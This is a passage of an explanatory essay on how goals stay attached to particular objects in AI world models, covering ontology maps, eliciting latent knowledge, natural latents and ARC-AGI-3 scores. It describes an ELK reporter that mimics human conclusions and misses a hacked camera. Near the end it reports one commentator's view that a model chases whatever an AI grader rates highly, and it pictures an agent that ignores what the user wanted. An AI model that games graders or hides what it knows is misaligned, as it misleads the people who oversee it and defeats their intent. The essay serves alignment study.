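| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first goal translates as hoped, since only the new right end has any value. The second becomes a goal of standing next to the right end, and the middle cell has about half as much value.

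The models don't match perfectly. If the agent is in new cell 3 and moves right, the new model puts it in new cell 4 with certainty. In the detour through the old model, the agent starts in old cell 2 or 3 with roughly equal probability, and moving right takes it to old cell 3 (with probability 0.503) or old cell 4. Old cell 3 maps back to new cell 4 with probability 0.715, and old cell 4 maps back to new cell 5. The detour therefore gives new cell 4 a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715 ≈ 0.36.

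De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It works here because the two ends of the corridor behave differently. A map that swapped them would be wrong about both the sensor readings and the effects of moving.

### Two bottles, two equally good maps

Identical objects don't provide such a difference. The 2011 paper does not discuss them, and the derivation below is an extension of its procedure.

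Suppose there is a full bottle and an empty one, with one in the drawer and the other on the table. The robot can wait or swap the bottles, and its camera detects only that each place has a bottle. The old model has two states, F when the full bottle is in the drawer and E when the empty one is. The goal is to have the full bottle in the drawer, so F is worth 1 and E is worth 0. The retrained model also has two states, 1 and 2. Waiting leaves the state unchanged, and swapping changes it to the other.

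Two maps now fit perfectly:

- φ turns 1 into F and 2 into E, so the translated goal is to reach state 1.
- φ′ turns 1 into E and 2 into F, so the translated goal is to reach state 2.

The total J is zero for either map when ψ is its inverse, yet the two maps give opposite goals. A compromise that turns each new state into F or E with equal probability would make every outcome worth 0.5, so the robot would have no reason to act. It also fits badly, adding ln 2 to J for each combination of the two states, two actions and two directions of translation, or 8 ln 2 ≈ 5.5 in all. The search would therefore settle on φ or φ′, depending on where it started.

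The same tie arises in larger models. Let π be the matrix that swaps the two bottles in every old state. The bottles are exchangeable if, for every action x:

πT₀ˣ = T₀ˣπ and A₀π = A₀

In other words, it makes no difference whether the swap comes before or after the action, and no sensor reading reveals it. Now take any maps φ and ψ, and replace them with φ′ = πφ and ψ′ = ψπ⁻¹. Then:

ψ′T₀ˣφ′ = ψπ⁻¹T₀ˣπφ = ψT₀ˣφ

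A₀φ′ = A₀πφ = A₀φ

The first two terms of J are therefore unchanged. In the other two, exchangeability means that π reorders both matrices in each comparison in the same way, which does not affect the divergence. The new maps fit exactly as well as the old ones, but they turn U into Uπφ, which is the same goal about the other bottle. With three identical cups, there are six equally good maps.

A test that distinguishes the objects breaks the tie. If the robot can tip a bottle and detect whether tablets fall out, F and E give different readings, so only one map fits. No such test exists for a borrowed cup and its exact duplicate. Real cups usually differ by a tiny scratch, but its effect on J could easily be smaller than the other errors in the fit.

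History can also remove the tie. Suppose that both models process the film of the parent shutting the full bottle in the drawer, after which the old model is in state F and the new one is in state 1. The designers can then add a penalty to J:

−log φ(F | 1)

This is zero for φ and infinite for φ′. One such moment is enough, as long as both models track the bottles correctly from then on. The penalty violates de Blanc's first requirement, that the map should depend only on the structure of the two models. It also can't be used if the new model starts from today's picture of the kitchen and hasn't processed the film. And if the new model has only the unlabelled state "a bottle in each place", no map can recover which bottle is where.

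### Asking for what the model has represented

The Alignment Research Center's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge addresses this problem. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to reveal what it represents about the world, and the report describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. In its main example, a diamond lies in a vault and a predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show. A second network, the reporter, reads the predictor's latent state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" If the answers were reliable, a designer could use them to define the goal.

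People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and it could learn either of two strategies from them. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes a "direct translator", which maps the predictor's representation of the vault onto a person's, and a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the predicted pictures. The two agree whenever the pictures are accurate. If a thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

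One strategy in ARC's *ELK prize results* compares two worlds with identical pictures, one with the diamond safe and one with the camera hacked and the diamond gone. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. But the answers could differ without being accurate, because a reporter could be responding to some other hidden fact, such as whether anybody had touched the camera.

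A replica makes the problem harder. Suppose the thief swaps the diamond for a perfect copy, and the predictor tracks both stones. If the people who label the training cases have only pictures of the vault, they can't label the two stones differently. A reporter that follows the copy will fit their labels as well as one that follows the original, just as φ and φ′ fit equally well. Labels from someone who had followed the original throughout would distinguish the two reporters.

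### Pointers and natural latents

*The Pointers Problem* asks more generally which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model. Sometimes none do, as when someone values the happiness of ghosts. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, mentions a similar case about an individual, the goal of locating a sister who doesn't exist. Likewise, a robot that has to return a cup should be able to report that the cup broke last week, rather than return the closest match.

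As language models have improved, it has become more plausible that people can pick out the right variables in a capable AI by describing what they want in English. This can still fail, because a description can fit two cups, and a system that understands a request may pursue something else.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about when translation must be possible. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

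- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The bias of a die nearly meets both conditions when X₁ and X₂ are two batches of 500 rolls. Either batch gives a good estimate of the bias, and someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second batch from the first.

If Λ is a natural latent, any latent variables Bob uses will determine it, as long as they satisfy mediation. Mediation requires Bob's variables to contain all the information that the two observations share, and redundancy means that Λ is part of that information. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, among variables that satisfy mediation, only natural latents have this guarantee.

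An informal essay also titled *Natural Latents* applies the idea to a wooden chair. The chair's shape stays the same over time, and the position of one part is enough to work out where the others are. This is a good account of why people treat the chair as one object, but it does not distinguish the chair from an identical one.

Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss identical objects, but their theorem has a consequence for them. Let Λ be the answer to the question "Is the full bottle the one in the drawer?", with either answer equally likely at first. Let X₁ and X₂ be photographs of the open drawer and the table, taken at different times while the bottles are closed. Neither photograph helps with the answer:

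H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 1 bit

This is the most uncertainty a yes-or-no question can have, so redundancy fails completely. Suppose instead that X₁ and X₂ are films from two cameras that both recorded the bottles continuously from the moment the parent held up the full one. Either film is enough to answer the question, so redundancy holds. Any latent variables that account for everything the films have in common must then determine which bottle is in the drawer. The theorem therefore guarantees a translation with films, which contain the history, but not with photographs.

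The theorem has limits even for ordinary concepts. In the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the results can fail if the two agents' predictions agree only roughly, which is likely for a person and a much more capable AI. A commenter there adds that people often care about things that ordinary sensors can't determine. Another commenter, on the informal essay, points out that you can't tell from a single atom of a dog that it belongs to a dog, so redundancy holds only for larger pieces, and sometimes not even for those. The reply accepts this as an open problem.

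### Gliders and their causes

Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, has explored a different approach using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. In his example, scientists who know none of this have two sensors, A and B, placed 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps, so by chance alone B should fire 100 steps after A on about 0.0001% of steps. It actually does so on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often.

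The scientists train a model that reproduces the readings, and they suspect that something in it corresponds to whatever travels from A to B. To find it, they look for an argument, in terms of the model's calculations, for why the pattern is so common. The argument might be that a certain group of five cells forms, passes A and reaches B if nothing gets in its way. Even a crude version predicts the pattern on about 0.004% of steps, 40 times the chance rate. For any new pair of readings, the scientists can check whether the events in the argument took place. If so, that group of cells, a glider, caused the readings. Otherwise, the readings were a coincidence or had another cause, such as tampering with the sensors.

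This approach suits individual objects better than the other approaches do, because it identifies a thing by what happened to it. A glider's cells change from moment to moment and it looks like every other glider, but the check concerns the one that passed A and then reached B. Christiano applies the same reasoning to a strawberry on a plate, where an atom-for-atom replica would not count as a strawberry because it would not have the usual origin.

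The same feature can make the method too strict. In the scientists' training data, gliders form by chance from the starting grid, and the argument includes this step. If a device called a glider gun later produces a glider, the method will classify it as an anomaly, even though it is a real glider. Christiano suggests looking for the latest common cause of the two readings, so that earlier events matter less, but does not show that this works. A goal about one bottle would require a similar choice about which parts of its past matter, counting the moment when the parent held it up but not its route to the pharmacy.

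### How far a safe method could go

*Implications of automated ontology identification* argues that a general solution would have to be suspiciously powerful. Suppose an automatic method learns from cases people can label, never answers yes when the right answer is no, and answers yes in at least one case that people could not label. The designers can add the new answers to the training data and run the method again. If every round makes some progress, the method will eventually answer every case correctly.

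Some of those cases depend on what people value. In one example, surgery turns a dog's body into its own mirror image. The dog seems healthy, but it starves because it can no longer use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond is as good as before. Factual answers about ordinary dogs and diamonds don't contain this difference, so it is unclear where the method could have learned it.

A commenter thinks the argument doesn't need the repetition, only two situations in which all the labelled cases are the same but the right answer to some further case differs. A safe method has to answer no to that further case, because the data doesn't show which situation is the real one. With the two bottles, for example, if none of the labels depends on which bottle is which, the full bottle could be in the drawer or on the table, and a safe method would have to answer no to "Is the full bottle in the drawer?"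 in both situations.

That is less of a limitation than it seems. Other readers replied that a planner doesn't need an answer in every case, because it can choose plans that lead to clear cases. With the two bottles, it would prefer plans in which they never get mixed up.

### How engineers attach goals now

Pärnpuu wrote in 2016 that ontology identification had not yet become a practical problem, because programmers could fix a system's representation in advance or intervene manually. Current methods still largely avoid the problem. They differ in whether they can express a goal about a particular object.

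The robot version of V-JEPA 2 takes a photograph as its goal, and the photograph cannot specify a particular bottle when a duplicate is available. It works if just one such bottle is within reach, but only because the robot has no other to choose. The method handles a change of ontology well, since engineers who retrain the encoder can encode the photograph again. This is possible because the goal is a sensory input. De Blanc notes that such goals are safe from ontological crises but considers them unsatisfactory.

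Dreamer, a family of agents from Danijar Hafner and colleagues, uses a learned reward predictor instead. The agent practises inside its world model, and a small network R estimates the reward from each latent state:

r_t = R(s_t)

The 2025 version, Dreamer 4, learned in this way to collect diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone. Any diamond met that goal, but a reward predictor can in principle also pick out a particular object by its role, such as "the cup that the person touched first". This requires a latent state that keeps track of the touched cup, and training examples in which identical cups change places and someone who followed the right cup assigns the rewards. If the touched cup always ends up on the left in training, R may learn to reward any cup on the left. Retraining the world model can also change what the numbers in s_t mean, and engineers then have to retrain R on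 the same examples.

In a third method, another model scores the predicted video against a text instruction. Text can easily specify a particular object, such as "the bottle I handed you this morning". But a scoring model that receives only the predicted video has no record of this morning, so it will give the same score to two futures that differ only in which bottle is where. It also needs the earlier video and has to track the bottle through it. On the shell game, models that answered directly were near chance, while some that reasoned first were nearly perfect. A planner that compares hundreds of possible futures may not have time to reason this way about each one. Even a perfect scoring model can't correct a world model that has swapped two identical bottles in its prediction without showing the swap.

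The last method states a condition on an explicit record, as in the systems that keep their objects in a program:

location(bottle_1) = drawer

This expresses "this one" exactly, provided that the tracker connects "bottle_1" with the right bottle. The designers can improve the rest of the system without affecting the goal, as long as the entries keep their numbers. But if they install a better tracker that starts from the current picture and gives the number 1 to the bottle on the table, the same condition will refer to the empty bottle. To prevent this, they have to match the old entries with the new ones by each bottle's position at the moment of the change.

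## Whether poor tracking stops a goal from being grounded

Someone can match a bottle's old entry with its new one only if the model has an entry for that bottle, and many learned models seem to have none. One might conclude that these models can't support a goal about one particular bottle at all. The argument has four steps:

1. Many goals concern particular things, such as one bottle or one borrowed cup.
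2. To pursue such a goal through a learned model, something in the model must go on standing for that thing while it is hidden, moved or changed.
3. In many learned models, that something is missing, too weak to affect behaviour, or present but unused.
4. So goals about particular things fail in those models.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true, but each premise needs qualifying, and the qualifications matter for deciding which goals are at risk.

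### Goals that any object will satisfy

Plenty of goals need only a kind of thing or an amount of it, such as ten clean cups on the shelf or two hundred tablets in the house. A diamond maximiser doesn't have to know which diamond is which. There is a simple test for goals of this sort. Let s be a full description of the kitchen, and let πs be the same kitchen with two look-alike objects in each other's places. A goal U ignores identity if, for every such exchange:

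U(πs) = U(s)

A robot can then judge whether the goal is met without knowing which cup is where. It still needs object permanence, because cups in a closed cupboard count towards the ten.

Some goals pass this test and still require the robot to track individuals while it works. Suppose a vet asks a robot to give each of three identical chicks one drop of medicine. The goal treats the chicks alike, but after the first drop the robot has to track which chick has had it. If it picks a chick at random for each of the three drops, the chance that each chick gets exactly one is 6/27, or about 22%. The robot could avoid the problem by moving each treated chick to another box, so that a chick's location shows whether it has been treated.

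So the first premise holds for fewer goals than it might seem, but it also holds for some jobs that don't mention a particular thing. It clearly holds for goals involving loans, promises, evidence and one patient's medicine.

### Looking again, and other substitutes for memory

The second premise requires something in the model to represent the object throughout, but a robot that has lost track of the only red cup in the house can still search for a red cup. Liu and Lee describe the difference in terms of computational complexity. If every object looks different, a model can find one by visual search instead of following it step by step. The search is in AC⁰, which makes it easier than tracking five identical objects, an NC¹-complete problem.

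However badly a model has lost track of a distinctive object, looking again is enough to identify it. If several objects look identical, looking again produces only a list of candidates, though a further test, such as tipping a bottle, can sometimes narrow the list.

A radio tag or barcode lets a robot tell two look-alikes apart again, and a database can record which code belongs to which object. This works well where people know in advance which things will matter. But the robot follows the tag rather than the thing its owner cares about. If the parent pours the tablets into the other bottle, the tag stays on the empty one.

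These substitutes show that the second premise is too strong as it stands, but a weaker version survives them. Let m(h) be everything the robot can consult after a history h: its latent state, its notes, any database, and whatever it would find by looking, scanning or tipping. Suppose that two equally likely histories, h and h′, leave it with the same information, and that no single course of action is right after both:

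m(h) = m(h′)

The robot then has to act the same way in both cases, or choose at random with the same odds. Its chances of success after h and after h′ therefore add up to at most 1, so their average is at most one half. This version is about the whole system, so the distinction can be kept in a notebook or on a sticker.

The robot can also still act correctly when one course of action is right after both histories. A robot that has lost track of which bottle holds the tablets can put both bottles on the top shelf. If it has to return one of three identical cups, it can hand over all three, as long as the owner of the other two doesn't mind. This doesn't work when two children's medicines are in identical bottles, because each child must get their own medicine and not the other's.

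To know when to cover every candidate, the robot needs some record of its own uncertainty. Kim restates a standard result about this. An exact belief state gives the probability of each possible state of the world in view of everything the agent has observed and done so far:

b_t = p(s_t | h_t)

This is enough to work out the best action for any reward that depends on the hidden state, provided the agent also knows how the world changes and how it produces observations and rewards. For a goal about one cup, the formula must use the labelled states.

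### From under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3

A little training has repaired some of the gaps. One model learned to write down a card's path, and another learned to keep a ball in a box. Both repairs were narrow, and people who already knew what was missing designed them. The case that learned models in general are catching up rests more on the progress of general-purpose agents, such as their dramatic progress on ARC-AGI-3.

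The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games. At each turn the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses an action. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. The designers assume only basic knowledge, including that objects persist, can collide and can pass out of sight behind others. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for the level is, up to a cap:

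(h / a)²

An agent that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 therefore scores 1%. In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% overall.

The games now have two official setups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September scores below. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The other recent scores come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

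| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

These results are good evidence that a general model can build an explicit record of a world it has not seen before. GPT-6 Astra's notes listed objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it had invented. One entry gave the turn, the player's position as "P=(24,20)", the direction the player faced, and that the player was carrying nothing. In a separate setup where it could run code, the model wrote programs for a maze game, including one that modelled moving patrols and one that compared its predictions with what it observed. The resulting record is close to the explicit state that engineers build into some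 world models by hand, except that the model chose the entries itself.

Scores also depend heavily on what an agent keeps from earlier moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces many of GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes to the test software, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapted setup at the lowest reasoning setting, compared with 62.7% with the standard setup at the highest. Faisal reports that one of this year's prizewinning papers lets a model use code to search a complete record of its observations and actions. Such a record could help with tracking because the agent can go back and follow an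 object that nobody had mentioned at the time, but the frames would still need to be close enough together to show where the object went.

But the scores are weak evidence of how well the agent tracks objects. The agent receives the current grid every turn, so it doesn't have to remember where a visible object is. The extra memory may have helped it remember rules or plans, and nobody has separated those benefits from any improvement in remembering hidden objects. Nothing in the games changes between the agent's actions, and when something moves across the screen, the agent can receive the intermediate frames. In a kitchen, by contrast, the child can open the drawer while the camera points elsewhere.

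The very low scores in March are no better evidence of poor tracking. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that on a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with software that researchers had built around it, so it did not fail because it could not read the grid. On another game, it scored 0.0% even with the same software. An agent can also solve many levels without learning anything. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) used an untrained method that explores by building a graph of the game's states and the actions that connect them. Such a graph need not track any particular object, yet the method solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in a preview version, well ahead of the language-model agents of the time.

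ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed aims, unlike most of the world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic world models, welcomes Astra's but adds in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. A more informative test would hide several identical pieces, move them, and report the scores on those levels separately.

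The shell game is closer to such a test. GPT-6.1 solved every short synthetic game, while GPT-6 Sol performed at chance unless it could reason first. The third premise therefore no longer holds for the best reasoning agents on short games. It still holds for many models that answer directly and for most of the video predictors and generators tested so far.

### What each failure does to a goal

"Poor tracking" covers several faults that affect a goal differently. The table shows how six of them affect the goal of keeping the full bottle of tablets away from the child. At the start, the full bottle is in the drawer and the empty one is on the table.

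| Failure | What the model contains | What the robot may do | Whether looking again helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | An empty drawer | Leave the drawer unguarded | Yes, if it opens the drawer |
| Frozen in an old state | The bottle in the drawer, after the child has taken it out | Guard an empty drawer | Yes, if it checks in time |
| Confused with another | The full bottle on the table, the empty one in the drawer | Guard the harmless bottle | No, unless it tips or weighs them |
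| Removed everywhere | Neither bottle, after someone threw out the empty one | Treat the job as finished | Yes, but it has no reason to look |
| Duplicated | The full bottle in two places | Guard both places, or only the wrong one | Yes, unless a look-alike is in one of them |
| Replaced by a habit | The bottle in the drawer, because bottles always stayed there in training | Guard the drawer after the parent has openly emptied it | Yes, but it expects no change |

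Researchers have seen each of these failures in some system. V-JEPA 2's predictor lost track of hidden balls within a fraction of a second. Some video generators bring an object back in the same state it was in when it left the frame, or split one cat into two. Vision-language models confuse identical cups. The removal tag in language models can delete the wrong pill, and the coin shortcut made a predictor predict a coin in a hand that no longer held one.

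The failures also differ in whether the robot can detect them. If its model places a bottle in the drawer but the camera shows that the drawer is empty, the prediction error should be large. A designer could use that error to trigger a search, although prediction error is an unreliable signal in current video models. Confusing two identical closed bottles produces no such error, so the robot will keep guarding the harmless one.

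How designers write the goal also matters. Suppose the model has two entries for one bottle. If the goal requires every entry to be out of reach, the system wastes some effort on a bottle that isn't there. Requiring at least one entry to be out of reach is dangerous, because the false entry could satisfy the goal while the real bottle is still within reach.

### How good is good enough

Even a tracker that rarely makes a mistake can become useless over a long series of events. Take three identical cups, and suppose that at each swap the tracker slips from the cup it is following to one of the other two with probability e, choosing either with equal probability. Let p_n be the chance that it is on the right cup after n swaps. It can be right after the next swap in two ways. It was right and didn't slip, or it was wrong and slipped back by luck:

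p_{n+1} = (1 − e) p_n + (e/2)(1 − p_n)

If the tracker starts on the right cup, this gives:

p_n = 1/3 + (2/3)(1 − 3e/2)ⁿ

The chance falls towards one in three, which is what guessing would give. The table shows how quickly.

| Error rate per swap | After 5 swaps | After 20 swaps | After 100 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 0.1% | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

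A tracker that handles 95% of swaps correctly sounds good, but after 20 swaps it is more likely to be on a wrong cup than on the right one. One can also turn the formula round and ask what error rate a task allows. To be right with probability q after n swaps, the tracker needs:

e ≤ (2/3)[1 − ((3q − 1)/2)^{1/n}]

For a 95% chance of returning the right cup, the tracking error rate can be at most about 1% per swap over five swaps, or about 0.26% over twenty. If a mistake could poison someone and the task requires a 99% chance, the limit over twenty swaps is about 0.05% per swap.

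The formula assumes a constant error rate and independent errors, but real models don't always meet those conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 got 96% of the five-swap cups videos right, which would imply about 88% after 16 swaps, but it scored 34%. Something else must go wrong in the longer videos, such as running out of room to reason or losing count of the swaps. GPT-6 Sol went from 84% to 78%, where the formula gives about 61%. With only 50 videos in the five-swap test, chance could account for much of that difference, but not for Opus's shortfall. A designer therefore can't safely estimate performance on long tasks from a score on short ones.

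Each check that identifies the right object sets n back to zero. With a 1% error rate and a successful check after every fifth swap, the tracker's chance of being right never falls below 0.95. The robot can check a bottle by tipping it, but it has no way to tell a cup from its exact duplicates.

Whether a model tracks objects well enough depends on how many confusing events happen between reliable checks, how often the model makes an error at each event, and how serious a mistake would be. A model that gets 5% of swaps wrong is good enough to fetch any clean cup. It is also good enough to return a particular cup that nobody has moved, because no swap has occurred.

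A robot that keeps calibrated probabilities can do better than one that simply trusts its tracker. After 20 swaps at a 5% error rate, the cup it has been following has a 47% chance of being the right one, and each of the other two has a 26% chance. If the goal is to keep the right cup off the floor, the robot should keep all three off the floor. If it has to return just one, it should tell the owner that it isn't sure.

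### Perfect tracking with no goal attached

Suppose a model tracks all three cups without error (e = 0) through any number of swaps, but represents them with internal codes that nobody can read. The designers want to give the robot a goal about the cup that someone touched first. If they can't tell which code stands for that cup and pick one at random, the robot has a one in three chance of pursuing the right cup.

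The error formula extends to this case. Let a_0 be the chance that the designers attached the goal to the right cup at the start. After n swaps, the chance that the goal is on the right cup is:

a_n = 1/3 + (a_0 − 1/3)(1 − 3e/2)ⁿ

With perfect tracking, a_n stays equal to a_0. Better tracking preserves correct and wrong attachments equally well.

The ARC-AGI-3 results contain a small version of this problem. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup where the software carries the model's reasoning forward in a form that outsiders can't read, and 70.3% in the standard setup, where the model has to rely on its visible notes. A designer could write a condition on the readable notes once someone had worked out that "P" stands for the player. There is no obvious way to do that with the hidden reasoning, which seems to contain something that makes the agent play better.

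Users usually avoid this problem by telling a general agent what they want and leaving it to connect their words with its own record. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test that step, because the agent has to discover an aim built into each game instead of being given one. Skill at discovering aims doesn't guarantee skill at interpreting stated ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judges that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, and that it is good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's assessment, drawn partly from other users' reactions, and it concerns instructions in general rather than particular objects. But such an agent could track an object correctly and still fail to do what the user wanted with it, for example by bringing the owner of a borrowed cup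 a nicer one even though it knew where the original was.
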